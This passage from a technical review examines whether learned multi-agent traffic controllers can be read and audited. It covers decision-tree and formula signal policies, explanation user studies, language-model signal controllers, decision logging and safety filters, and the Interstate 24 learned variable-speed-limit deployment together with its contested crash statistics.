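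The phase with the highest score gets the green light. Suppose the first two rules have a weight of one and the bonus is 0.1. Phase 0 is green, and its two movements each have a pressure of 0.1, so it scores 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.4. Phase 3 has one movement with a pressure of 0.3 and one with zero, so it scores 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. The signal switches to phase 3.

Xie and colleagues screen their formulas for three properties, which an engineer can also check by reading the rules:

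- More traffic must not lower a phase's score. A longer queue before the junction raises the first sum and may raise the second, so the rules pass.
- A phase without traffic should have the lowest priority. An empty phase scores 0, or 0.1 if it is green, so a single movement with a pressure above 0.05 is enough to replace it.
- The signal should not abandon the current phase without a reason. The third rule prevents a switch when two phases are otherwise equal.

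However, the screening happens before the program adds the fixed bonuses, which for this junction are 0.42, 0.42, 0.24 and −0.34 for phases 0 to 3. With the weights assumed above, an empty phase 0 that is already green scores 0.52 after its bonus. A single movement in phase 3 then needs a pressure above 0.43 to get a green light, so a considerable queue could wait while nobody uses the junction. The exact threshold depends on the real weights, but the engineer can find the cause in the program and remove the bonus from empty phases.

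The engineer may also notice that none of the three rules takes waiting time into account. A lone car on a side road can wait indefinitely if the main road stays busy, which is a failure of liveness. The Hangzhou formula from SymLight has the same weakness, and squaring $DI$ makes it worse. A maximum waiting time would solve the problem in both cases. With a neural network, an engineer would find the problem only if a simulation happened to include such a car.

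### Do readable policies perform worse?

With the three-rule policy, vehicles needed 84.0 seconds on average, compared with 86.0 with the neural network and 104.0 with MaxPressure, a classic controller that uses pressure alone. Liao and colleagues compared controllers more broadly, on six simulated road networks. The table gives average travel times in seconds and includes the fastest neural controller for each road network.

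| Road network | MaxPressure | Fastest neural controller | π-Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou, first junction | 121 | 103 | 92 |
| Hangzhou, second junction | 139 | 121 | 119 |
| Los Angeles | 588 | 490 | 446 |
| Atlanta | 261 | 248 | 233 |
| Jinan | 340 | 295 | 275 |
| Manhattan | 316 | 196 | 205 |

π-Light was faster than every neural controller except in Manhattan. Liao and colleagues report that SymLight was the fastest of all in each network, with 410 seconds in Los Angeles. The readable programs also coped better with unfamiliar streets. A π-Light program from a single Hangzhou junction achieved 487 seconds in Los Angeles. MPLight needed 865 seconds after the same move and 578 when it had trained in Los Angeles.

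Part of SymLight's lead may come from its objective rather than the form of its policy. Its search optimised average travel time, the measure used in the comparison, while the neural controllers learned from local rewards such as queue length. Liao and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, but it means the result doesn't show that formulas are better than networks in general.

Xie and colleagues' results are more mixed. They copied five neural controllers in 35 combinations of road network and traffic. One of the five, EcoLight, can normally only keep the current phase or move to the next, so they also tested a version that can choose any phase.

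| Network copied | Average travel time saved | Cases at least as fast as the network | Same decision as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLight | 11.5% | 17 of 35 | 71% |
| FRAP | 11.8% | 24 of 35 | 63% |
| MPLight | 0.5% | 21 of 35 | 73% |
| EcoLight, keep or switch | −18.1% | 15 of 35 | 84% |
| EcoLight, any phase | 22.7% | 30 of 35 | 48% |
| TinyLight | −8.4% | 21 of 35 | 64% |

The copies of CoLight saved 11.5% on average because of a few large gains, but they were slower than the network in more than half of the cases. The copies of TinyLight were at least as fast as the network in 21 cases, but a few large losses outweighed these in the average.

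Fidelity was a poor guide to performance. The copies that agreed with their network most often lost the most time, while those that agreed least often saved the most. Xie and colleagues' explanation is that switching errors accumulate. Travel times were 14% longer than with the networks when the search rewarded only fidelity, and 13% shorter when it rewarded only performance. An agreement of 84% is also less impressive given that choosing randomly between "keep" and "switch" would reach 50%.

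At the junction in Utah, Ault and colleagues' readable policy reduced delays by up to 19.4% compared with conventional signals that respond to detectors, but the neural network reduced them further. A slower search found settings that let the same kind of policy match the network, with up to 30% less delay than conventional signals. That search needed about 600 simulated days of traffic just to match the conventional signals, so it is too slow for learning on the street. The readable policy could therefore perform as well as the network, but good settings were hard to find quickly.

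Readable rules may also be worse at planning ahead. The formulas above score only the current traffic, whereas a network learns how the current choice affects later rewards. *SignalClaw* (2026), which develops signal rules with a language model, acknowledges this gap and suggests rules that account for whether clearing a queue now would stop it from blocking the previous junction 30 seconds later.

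The loss in performance from using trees is clearest when agents move around one another. In the game with three targets, HYDRAVIPER's trees had a penalty 18% higher than the networks', and no other tree method did more than slightly better. One reason is that a tree that tests one distance at a time needs many thresholds to find out which of two cars is nearer to a junction. If the designer adds the difference between the two distances as a measurement, a single test is enough.

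Signal control is an easier case because a few queue lengths contain most of the information a controller needs. None of these results shows that a small tree could replace a driving policy like Gigaflow's.

### How much can a person follow?

Milani and colleagues limited their trees to a depth of 6 because researchers generally consider small trees interpretable. Chen, Milani and colleagues measured performance and computing time, and used a depth of 4 because those trees performed best, slightly ahead of trees of depth 5. Neither study tested whether people could follow the trees, so neither limit is evidence of what a person can understand.

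Chen, Milani and colleagues cite research on the card game Hanabi to argue that people understand and trust learned agents less than simpler ones, even when the learned agents perform better. They also cite a study in which shallow trees were easier to understand than neural networks. These comparisons support simpler policies, but a traffic authority can't use them to determine how many rules its engineers can handle.

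Whether a policy is readable probably depends on the task. An engineer can explain one decision by following a single path through a tree, with at most four tests at depth 4 and six at depth 6. To approve the policy, the engineer has to check the whole tree, which can have 15 tests at depth 4 and 63 at depth 6. The seven trees for Ingolstadt can have 105 tests in total. A formula shared by all junctions is much shorter, but people may find the result of a multiplication harder to predict than the result of a yes-or-no test.

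### Readable trees, unreadable teams

Even an engineer who understands every tree can be surprised by the team's behaviour. Milani and colleagues examined which measurements most influenced the two defenders' decisions. With IVIPER, both defenders concentrated on the real target. Each tree looks reasonable by itself, but when both defenders guard the real target, they leave the decoy uncovered and reveal to the adversary which target is real. With MAVIPER, the two defenders usually concentrated on different targets.

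The same thing can happen at the junction. The rule "wait if the other car is at least as close as you, otherwise go" looks sensibly cautious, but it causes a deadlock if both cars follow it and stop at the same distance from the junction. An engineer can find this mistake by reading both cars' copies of the rule together and checking what happens in a tie.

Working out by hand how the agents' decision trees interact becomes impractical as the team grows. Two trees with 16 leaves each have 256 combinations of leaves, and seven have about 268 million. Many combinations can never occur, but reading the trees separately doesn't reveal which ones. A verification program can search the combinations more systematically than a person can, and small trees are easier for it to check than neural networks.

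Sharing one formula across junctions leaves less to read, but the junctions still affect one another. $LI\times DI^2$ does not include how much traffic is already on the road beyond the junction. That may be harmless at the single junction where the search found the formula. In a city grid, the same formula could send cars into a road that is already full, and they could block the junction behind them. An engineer can see from the formula that this measurement is missing, but predicting how far the queues would spread requires simulating the whole network, because the spread depends on all the signals and the traffic between them.

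## Do explanations and records let people audit what the agents did?

Small decision trees and formulas can control traffic signals, but for cars and drones the controller is usually still a neural network. To find out why a team of these networks acted as it did, people can use post-hoc explanations or a record of what each agent observed and did.

### Dividing an outcome among agents

Suppose two neighbouring signals, A and B, switch from fixed timings to learned policies and together save 60 vehicle-hours of delay a day. With only A's learned policy the saving would be 30, and with only B's it would be 10. The Shapley value, which can also assign credit during training, divides the 60 between them. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ agents and $v(S)$ is the outcome when only the agents in $S$ use their learned policies, agent $i$'s share is

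$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

With two agents, each agent's share is the average of what it adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins second. A adds 30 if it joins first and 60 − 10 = 50 if it joins second, so its share is 40. B adds 10 if it joins first and 60 − 30 = 30 if it joins second, so its share is 20.

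The shares depend on what replaces an agent that is left out. Suppose car A runs a red light and hits car B, which had a green light, and the crash carries a penalty of 100 points. If a car that is left out is replaced by one that brakes, leaving out either car prevents the crash, so each is assigned 50 points. If the replacement follows the traffic rules instead, leaving out B changes nothing, because B was already following them, so A is assigned 100 points and B zero. Both calculations are correct, so an auditor has to check which replacement the designer chose.

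Since the number of subsets grows so quickly, the outcomes in practice come from a simulator, usually for a sample of the subsets.

### Who did what, and in what order

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) use a diagram of tasks to summarise how the agents worked together, which Shapley values don't describe. Suppose drone 1 inspects a landing site and then helps drone 2 lift a crate, while drone 3 photographs a bridge. The program reads each drone's log separately and draws one node per task, labelled with the drones that took part. It then adds an arrow from each task to the next one in the same drone's log and removes redundant arrows. An arrow leads from "inspect" to "lift", but no path connects "photograph" to either, because the logs don't show whether it came before or after them.

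Boggess and colleagues prove that the diagram contains every agent's full sequence of tasks and is consistent with the order in every log. The proof covers a single episode, and 100 episodes of a search-and-rescue simulation with nine robots produced 100 different diagrams. The algorithm also gives each task a single node, so if a traffic signal returned to the same phase hundreds of times a day, each occurrence would need a separate label.

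From many such diagrams, a second program answers three types of question:

- "When do drones 1 and 2 lift the crate?" The program looks for the shortest set of conditions that separates the moments when they lift it from all others. A template turns the result into a sentence such as "Drone 1 must inspect the site, and drone 3 may need to photograph the bridge." The word "may" marks tasks whose order is unknown.
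- "Why don't they lift it now?" The program compares the present situation with successful episodes and lists what is missing.
- "What do they do next?" The program lists the tasks that followed, and separately those that may have followed.

These answers describe regularities in simulated episodes. If drone 1 always happened to inspect the site first in those episodes, the answer could use "must" for the inspection even if the networks would lift the crate without one. The answers can also be vague. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the answer contained 153 uncertain conditions and no certain ones.

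### Did people understand the agents better?

Boggess and colleagues tested the summaries on 20 people and the answers on another 21, recruited through university mailing lists. Every participant used both the new method and a baseline adapted from single-agent research. For the summaries, the baseline showed a separate graph of task sequences for each robot, with the most likely sequence highlighted. Participants answered questions such as whether one task always comes before another. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with the new summaries and 3.1 with the baseline. Of seven ratings, including understanding, satisfaction and trust, only completeness was significantly higher for the new summaries, and that difference would not be significant after correcting for seven tests.

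The second group predicted what four search-and-rescue robots would do. Participants were significantly more accurate with the new explanations on all three types of question. The average improvement was very large, at 2.2 to 3.0 times the standard deviation of individual improvements. All seven ratings were also higher, and participants didn't need more time. However, the baseline listed only conditions that were certain, while the questions included the answer "maybe" or asked for every task that could follow. Some of the advantage therefore comes from giving participants information they needed to answer correctly, which the baseline left out.

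In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should judge explanations by what people can do with them, because ratings only measure opinions. For debugging and fault investigation, they suggest testing whether people can predict an agent's next action, identify its goal or find a change in the situation that would alter its action.

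In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 100 people and the video game Ms. Pacman. They trained one agent for each of four goals: eating dots, hunting ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Participants saw a game situation with an explanation and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

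| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action in words | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only its rewards were negative. Even with the videos, participants recognised this agent in only 45% of cases, and in 21% they thought it was trying to survive. An engineer checking a car for a badly chosen reward could make the same mistake. Participants were often overconfident, and how well they thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy. High trust ratings are therefore weak evidence that an explanation works.

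Explanations can also be tested by having people work alongside an agent. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) had 38 people play the cooking game Overcooked with a learned partner. One part of the partner's policy chooses a subtask, such as fetching an onion, and another part carries it out. The explanations gave the chosen subtask, so they came directly from the policy's decision. Fourteen people received them as text, ten heard them and fourteen received none.

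Explanations did not significantly improve the score, which averaged 114 points with them and 125 without. The study could detect only large effects, and most participants were experienced gamers, so it doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Participants who heard the explanations rated their bond with the partner at 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 for those who read them as text and 4.7 for those who got none. One participant complained that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another. The announcements were accurate when they appeared, but the policy chose a new subtask at every time step, ten times a second. If a car announced "I am giving way" but could change its plan that often, another driver could not rely on the announcement.

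In *xSRL*, Shefin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that steers a simulated vehicle past obstacles to a target. They asked 270 people what the agent would do, why, and whether it would arrive safely. For the agent with a safety mechanism, participants answered 69% of questions correctly when shown estimates of risk and reward, 74% when shown a graph summarising the policy, and 77% when shown both. For agents under attack without a safety mechanism, the figures were 48%, 60% and 60%.

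Shefin and colleagues also measured the combined explanation's fidelity, or how often the graph predicted the action the agent took. It ranged from 32% to 63%, depending on the agent, so someone who understood the graph perfectly could still be wrong about many of the agent's actions.

None of these user studies involved real traffic or tested traffic engineers. Boggess and colleagues used grid worlds, two studies used video games, and the navigation task had only one agent.

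### Signal controllers that give reasons in words

Transport researchers have tried using a large language model as the traffic signal controller so that the controller explains its own decisions. *LLMLight* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2023) converts the number of waiting and approaching vehicles in each lane into text. The prompt also describes the task, lists the available phases and includes advice to favour long queues over distant vehicles. The model writes an analysis, for example that the north and south lanes have the most waiting vehicles, and then chooses the phase that gives those lanes a green light.

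Lai and colleagues also trained a smaller model, LightGPT, on analyses written by GPT-4. They kept an analysis only if a separately trained value network rated its chosen phase highest. This filter checks the chosen phase but not whether the analysis is right.

In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) deliberately left reasoning out of their training examples. Human experts approved or corrected the choice of best signal phase for 3,000 traffic situations, and the model earned rewards for choosing that phase and for using the required format. It then trained on a simulated network of 16 junctions, with rewards based on queues and waiting times. Signals can send messages to their neighbours, for example about an approaching ambulance. Zou and colleagues, who developed the model, report that it now controls signals used by more than 55,000 drivers a day, and that it has reduced average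 queues by over 5% and halved operators' workload.

In *ProcessLight*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several of these controllers in simulation. They trained the learning controllers on an artificial road network and tested them on traffic data from two Chinese cities. The table gives average travel times in seconds. AdvancedCoLight is a neural controller that does not output reasons for its decisions.

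| Controller | Jinan 1 | Jinan 2 | Jinan 3 | Hangzhou 1 | Hangzhou 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxPressure | 305 | 318 | 298 | 344 | 439 |
| AdvancedCoLight | 299 | 293 | 286 | 329 | 408 |
| LLMLight | 298 | 311 | 292 | 337 | 421 |
| Traffic-R1 | 300 | 313 | 294 | 335 | 421 |
| ProcessLight | 289 | 293 | 284 | 315 | 407 |

AdvancedCoLight was faster than Traffic-R1 in all five cases and faster than LLMLight in four. Zhao and colleagues' own method was the fastest in four and practically level in the fifth. A controller that writes out reasons can therefore perform about as well as one that doesn't, at least in simulation. *OracleTSC*, however, reports that existing methods of training language models by reinforcement learning are unstable and bring only limited improvements.

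### Do the stated reasons cause the action?

Zou and colleagues warn that a language model's account of another controller's decisions may not match that controller's real logic. Their own model writes its reasons before it chooses a phase, so the reasons can influence the choice. But its training rewards only the phase, the resulting traffic and the format, so if the model misreads a queue and still picks the best phase, training reinforces the mistake along with the choice.

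Zhao and colleagues try to prevent this by making the reasoning checkable. Their model works through fixed steps, such as assessing local demand, downstream congestion and fairness between phases. Each step includes claims such as "the east–west queue is longer than the north–south queue", which a program compares with the traffic data. A step with a false claim receives a penalty even if the final choice is right. The full method shortened travel times by about 5% in Jinan and 6% in Hangzhou compared with rewarding only the outcome.

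They also test whether a step influences the decision. The program deletes step $k$ and measures how far the probabilities of the phases move from the original distribution $p$ to the new one $p_{-k}$:

$$b_k=D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p,\,p_{-k}),\qquad I_k=\frac{b_k}{\sum_j b_j}.$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero if the two distributions are identical. Zhao and colleagues sorted situations by the factor that determined the best phase, such as downstream congestion. The step about that factor generally had the highest importance $I_k$.

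This is the most direct evidence that stated reasons affect a signal's choice, but it shows only their relative importance. Suppose a model writes two steps, and deleting them changes the probabilities by 0.001 and 0.003. Their importance scores are 25% and 75%, the same as if the changes had been 0.1 and 0.3. The scores therefore can't show whether the choice of phase was almost fixed before the model wrote anything. An auditor would also need the unscaled values $b_k$.

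*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) describes direct control by a language model as problematic because signal control is safety-critical and leaves little time for decisions. In its design, another controller proposes actions, a safety filter checks them, and the language model advises and explains. This design protects traffic from the language model's mistakes, but when the model explains the other controller's choice, the explanation is again post-hoc and has the mismatch that Zou and colleagues describe.

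### What a record must contain

Explanations can be wrong, so investigators need facts that don't depend on them. Suppose cars A and B nearly collide at the junction. The table shows the timestamped data A would have to store for each decision.

| Stored item | Example | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | B is 31 metres from the junction | Whether A's data matched B's real position |
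| Messages received, with sending and arrival times | B's position, 0.4 seconds old | Whether the radio link met the filter's assumptions |
| Proposed action | Accelerate at 2 m/s² | What the policy would have done on its own |
| Applied action and the car's response | Brake at 1 m/s²; the car slowed at 1 m/s² | Whether the brakes followed the command |
| Rule that changed the action, with its values | Required gap to B | Whether the filter calculated correctly |
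| Software version and settings | Network 4.1, filter with λ = 0.5 | Which program to run again |

In this example, the brakes worked and the filter calculated correctly, but the position data was delayed. B was driving at 10 metres per second and had moved 4 metres since it sent its position. A statement such as "A braked because B was close" would not show that the delay caused the near-collision.

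Both cars' clocks have to agree. If they differ by half a second, investigators may get the order of arrival wrong. Accurate timestamps would also settle many of the cases where Boggess and colleagues' explanations can only use "may". However, knowing that one task came before another doesn't prove that the second depended on it.

Some systems need additional entries in their records. The drone filter that works best in Zongo and Wei's tests corrects the observation instead of the action, so its record needs both the reported and the corrected positions. Action masking may leave no rejected proposal to store, so the record needs the probabilities from before the masking. A language model's record needs the full prompt and the text produced. In *CoLLMLight*, a system of cooperating traffic signals, the reasoning runs asynchronously, so the record should also show which traffic data each piece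 of reasoning used.

Engineers can use a complete record to rerun a decision. If they run the same software version on the stored observation, with the same random draw and any internal memory restored, they should get the same proposed action. They can then change one number, such as B's distance, and see whether the action changes. This tests the network itself, so it avoids the problem of fidelity, but it shows only A's immediate response. To find out whether the cars would still have come close, engineers also need B's policy or an assumption about how B would have reacted.

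Numerical observations are small enough to store without serious difficulty. If each observation consists of 500 four-byte numbers and the car stores ten observations a second, an hour of driving takes up 72 megabytes. Camera images would take up far more.

### What a shield or filter adds

A filter changes a network's decision because a particular condition failed. When it acts, it can record the condition, the values it used and the size of the change. This part of the record is exact even if nobody can interpret the policy.

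Shefin and colleagues' study shows the difference between storing such a decision and reconstructing it. Their safety mechanism replaces the policy's action whenever the estimated risk exceeds a threshold, so every action is either a "task decision" or a "safety decision". Their graph groups similar situations and gives each group its most common label. These labels identified the responsible component in only 59% of steps for one safety policy and 95% for another. Logging each decision as the mechanism makes it would give the correct label at every step.

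The exact part may cover only the last steps of a decision. In Shefin and colleagues' system, a neural network estimates the risk. An investigator can see from the log that the estimate was above the threshold, but not why it was so high. If a filter instead calculates braking distances from speeds and positions, an investigator can repeat the whole calculation by hand.

A filter also does not explain the actions it leaves unchanged, which were the great majority in Xu and colleagues' tests. For these, a log would show that the action met the safety conditions but not why the policy chose it. If a car waits for no apparent reason, or always lets cars from one road go first, the filter's log would not explain why.

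Investigators also need the records of every vehicle involved. When drones from two companies come too close, one company's record shows which messages its drone received and how it responded, but not whether the other drone's filter failed or was never switched on.

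## What happened when such systems ran on real roads?

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained with MAPPO began to set the speed limits on 17 miles (27 kilometres) of Interstate 24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro, Tennessee. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who developed the system, describe it in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* as the first of its kind in the field. The road carries about 160,000 vehicles a day and has stop-and-go traffic every weekday morning. The speed-limit signs are on 67 gantries roughly half a mile apart, and each gantry is an agent that chooses a new limit every 30 seconds.

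Lower speed limits warn drivers of slow traffic ahead, so they are driving more slowly when they reach the end of a queue. The signs had been running a hand-written algorithm since 20 June 2023, which matters when interpreting the crash statistics.

### From eight simulated signs to 67 real ones

Zhang and colleagues trained the agents jointly, but only eight at a time, in a simulation of seven miles of the interstate with eight signs upstream of a busy slip road. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived, enough to form a queue, and in the second hour half as many. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, but those who did also slowed the drivers behind them. All eight agents shared one network. The researchers tested copies of it on 34 simulated signs and then used it on all 67 real signs.

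Adding signs is easy because each agent needs only five numbers. Four are the speed of the traffic and how densely it occupies the road, measured near the agent's own gantry and near the next one upstream. The fifth is the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. The reward encourages high limits on a clear road, penalises them in congestion, and encourages limits that fall smoothly towards a queue.

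The signs choose one after another, starting with the one farthest downstream, so each agent has its downstream neighbour's decision before making its own. This differs from two cars choosing at the same moment at a junction.

The developers trained the system in simulation partly because construction delays left them without roadside devices or their data (Tennessee Department of Transportation, 2025, *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*). The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) concludes from the project, in *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams*, that future projects should have reliable devices and data before they develop a model.

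Before the launch, the policy ran in an open loop, receiving live radar data but not controlling the signs. Zhang and colleagues used these tests to refine the algorithm. New versions still go through about a month of open-loop testing, followed by acceptance tests with the traffic management centre's software. Open-loop tests can expose unsuitable speed limits, but they can't show how drivers would respond, because no driver sees the limits.

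### Four rules for the numbers on the signs

The reward encourages smooth slow-downs but doesn't ensure them, so Zhang and colleagues added four rules.

The first rule comes from the federal manual on traffic control devices. As drivers approach slow traffic, the limit may drop by at most 10 miles per hour (mph) from one sign to the next. The signs can show 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph, and an action mask removes every limit more than 10 mph above the one downstream. With 40 mph posted downstream, the mask leaves 30, 40 and 50. Limits may rise by any amount, so a sign can show 30 when the next one shows 70. Like the rule for two cars at a junction, this rule restricts combinations of actions, but because the signs choose in order, the mask excludes no permitted combination.

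The second rule, speed matching, keeps the limits close to the speed of traffic. It applies when the policy chooses 30 mph, or chooses 70 on a busy road. The program then replaces the choice with the next multiple of ten above the measured speed, but never goes below 30 or above 70. For example, if the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 43 mph, the sign shows 50. It can show only 40 if the next sign downstream shows 30, because the 10 mph rule still applies.

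The traffic management centre required speed matching partly so that it could easily explain the limits to motorists. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more exotic strategies for dissolving stop-and-go waves, such as slowing free-flowing traffic long before it reaches a wave. The requirement doesn't make the neural network easier to interpret, but drivers can usually see a reason for the posted limit.

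The third rule caps each limit at the legal maximum for that stretch of road, 70 mph in most places and 65 or 55 in others. The fourth removes "bounces", where a single sign shows a higher limit than both its neighbours. If three signs in a row showed 30, 60 and 50, drivers would speed up only to slow down again. The program lowers the middle sign to 50, the higher of its neighbours' limits. The formula in an earlier paper, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses the lower of the two, which would give 30.

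The cap comes after the mask, and this order matters. If a 70 mph stretch led directly into a 55 mph stretch, the mask would let both signs show 70. The cap would then lower only the second sign, leaving a drop of 15 mph. The traffic management centre's software therefore checks all the limits again before posting them.

The rules govern only the numbers on the signs, so they don't ensure that drivers slow down or that nobody crashes.

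### How often the rules overrode the policy

The system made about 34 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang and colleagues report that up to 98% of the time, none of the last three rules changed the policy's choice. The share depends on which gantries and hours they count.

| Gantries counted | Westbound, all day | Westbound, rush hour | Eastbound, all day | Eastbound, rush hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
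| All | 81.3% | 78.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Only those with the standard 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 93.0% | 97.6% | 86.5% |

Six gantries in each direction have a maximum speed limit below 70. The policy was trained on identical signs, so it still selects 70 at these gantries when traffic is light, and the program has to correct it.

The rush-hour figures are more informative than the daily ones, since 70 mph is an easy choice on an empty road. In the eastbound rush hour, the rules changed 13.5% of decisions even at gantries with the standard maximum, mostly through speed matching. All these figures count a decision as the policy's own even when the mask had already removed its preferred limit, so they don't show how often the network would have followed all four rules by itself.

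### Earlier and more accurate warnings

Zhang and colleagues compared the learned policy with the latest version of the hand-written algorithm, which ran in parallel without controlling the signs. Cameras recorded traffic on about four miles of the road during 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever traffic fell below 30 mph between two gantries, the sign before that stretch should have shown 30. The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of cases and the hand-written algorithm in 74.4%. The reported 14% improvement is the difference in percentage points. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7% respectively.

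The result depends heavily on how the researchers measured the traffic. When they evaluated the learned policy with roadside radar data, it appeared to give 98.0% of the necessary warnings. But the radar data are averages, which miss some short slow-downs, and the policy received the same data as its input. When Zhang and colleagues gave the policy the more detailed camera data instead, its real success rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. Better sensors could therefore have prevented nearly half of the missed warnings without any change to the policy.

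The learned policy also responded faster to unexpected congestion, such as a queue behind a crash. Across 546 such events, it reacted in less than a minute on average, while the hand-written algorithm took 2.15 minutes. Zhang and colleagues put the reduction in response time at 75%. The traffic management centre typically recorded an event more than nine minutes after it began. Some of its staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as an alarm and check the nearby cameras.

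### Did the learned policy prevent crashes?

Zhang and colleagues also report that the system reduced the crash rate by 26% and halved the rate of secondary crashes, which result from an earlier crash. They compared the year before the signs went live with the year after. For the earlier year, they used old radar data to work out when the signs would have lowered the limit.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
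|---|---|---|---|
| While the limit was, or would have been, lowered | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| At other times | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Both together | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of the 14% reduction and the 12% rise. The Tennessee Department of Transportation gives the reduction as 14%, as does the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits*.

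Comparing full years removes seasonal effects, but the figures aren't adjusted for traffic, which grew by 6.6%, or compared with those from another highway. The rise in crashes at other times suggests crashes might have increased without the signs. However, those crashes mostly happened in free-flowing traffic, so they are a poor guide to what would have happened in congestion.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of the learned policy from that of variable speed limits in general. The "after" year began in June 2023, but the learned policy didn't take over until March 2024, so it set the limits for only about 28% of that year. Hand-written algorithms can reduce crashes too. In their earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end collisions after variable limits were introduced.

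Gu and Han (2025) used a stronger method in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, a study sponsored by the Tennessee department. They used three other highway sections near Nashville to predict how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the new signs. There were 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14.0% fewer than the 1,314 predicted. Their figures for all levels of severity add up to a total about 6% below the prediction.

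Some of the published percentages are unreliable. Gu and Han report an 18.1% reduction in crashes with suspected serious injuries, but their table lists 34 such crashes where 29 were predicted, an increase. A federal summary of the study, *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee's I-24 Smart Corridor* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026), presents the 18.1% as a reduction in all crashes.

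Gu and Han found a much smaller fall in secondary crashes than Zhang and colleagues did. They counted 213 in the two years before the signs and 174 in the two years after, a reduction of 18%. There were 78 in the first year with signs, mostly under the hand-written algorithm, and 96 in the second, after the learned policy had taken over. The second-year count was almost the same as the 97 in the last year without signs. The numbers are too small to rank the algorithms, but they provide no evidence that the learned policy prevented more secondary crashes.

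Gu and Han found that after the signs went live, rush-hour delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound, and congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier. They suggest that the system's cautious settings may contribute to the longer congestion. But traffic also grew, and westbound travel times had already been rising by about three minutes a year.

The Tennessee department says it was difficult to tell which part of the project caused a change. For example, signs that close individual lanes after a crash went live on the same day as the variable limits. Alternating the two algorithms week by week would test the learned policy better, and drivers would have variable limits throughout.

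### The system in 2026

It is uncertain which algorithm controls the signs in 2026. The Tennessee department's undated status page, *Interstate 24 SMART Corridor*, describes the corridor as actively managed. It also describes the second construction phase as unfinished, but the department's 2025 report lists that phase as complete, so the page may be out of date. The July 2026 federal summary of the speed-limit system uses data only up to December 2024.

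The evidence for 2025 is clearer. On the first anniversary of the launch, CPS-VO published a statement with counts of 70 million decisions and 55 million trips. Zhang and colleagues wrote that the policy was operating continuously.

The 2025 sources differ on whether the policy is still learning. Zhang and colleagues describe training a policy in simulation and then installing it. The Tennessee department writes that the system is "now learning from real-world scenarios". If the policy changes during operation, the warning results from June 2024 apply to an older version. The four rules would still apply, because they don't depend on what the network has learned.

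Zhang and colleagues published the deployed algorithm with recorded inputs and outputs from one morning rush hour, so outsiders can rerun those decisions. They suggest copying the network into a simpler policy to understand its logic, but leave this for future work.

### A hundred cars on the same road

Sixteen months before the learned speed limits, the CIRCLES research consortium tested automated cars on Interstate 24 to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The test ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to the camera project I-24 MOTION. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports that 100 cars drove in the morning rush hour on five days with level 2 autonomy, which means that a human driver supervises the car. Some controllers were based on mathematical models and others on machine learning.

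Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe a learned controller for this stretch of road in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Real-World Trajectory Data*. The controller sets the car's acceleration based on its own speed, the speed and distance of the car ahead, and delayed reports on traffic farther along the road. The automated cars don't communicate with each other and did not train together. In each training run, one automated car drove in front of 24 simulated human drivers. Lichtlé and colleagues propose multi-agent training as a next step.

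A failsafe overrides the network and brakes at 3 metres per second squared if the time to a collision falls below 6 seconds. The calculation uses a speed slightly higher than the car's actual speed, so the failsafe brakes when the gap falls to 30 metres even if both cars are driving at 30 metres per second.

This does not guarantee safety. If the car ahead suddenly brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops within 56 metres. Counting the gap between the cars, the automated car then has 86 metres to stop in, but it needs 150. Lichtlé and colleagues chose the failsafe's values by rule of thumb and added another safety layer for when the controller runs on a real car. In the trial, the human driver could also brake.

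In simulation, automating one car in 25 improved fuel economy by about 15% in the traffic with the most stop-and-go waves, while throughput fell by 5%.

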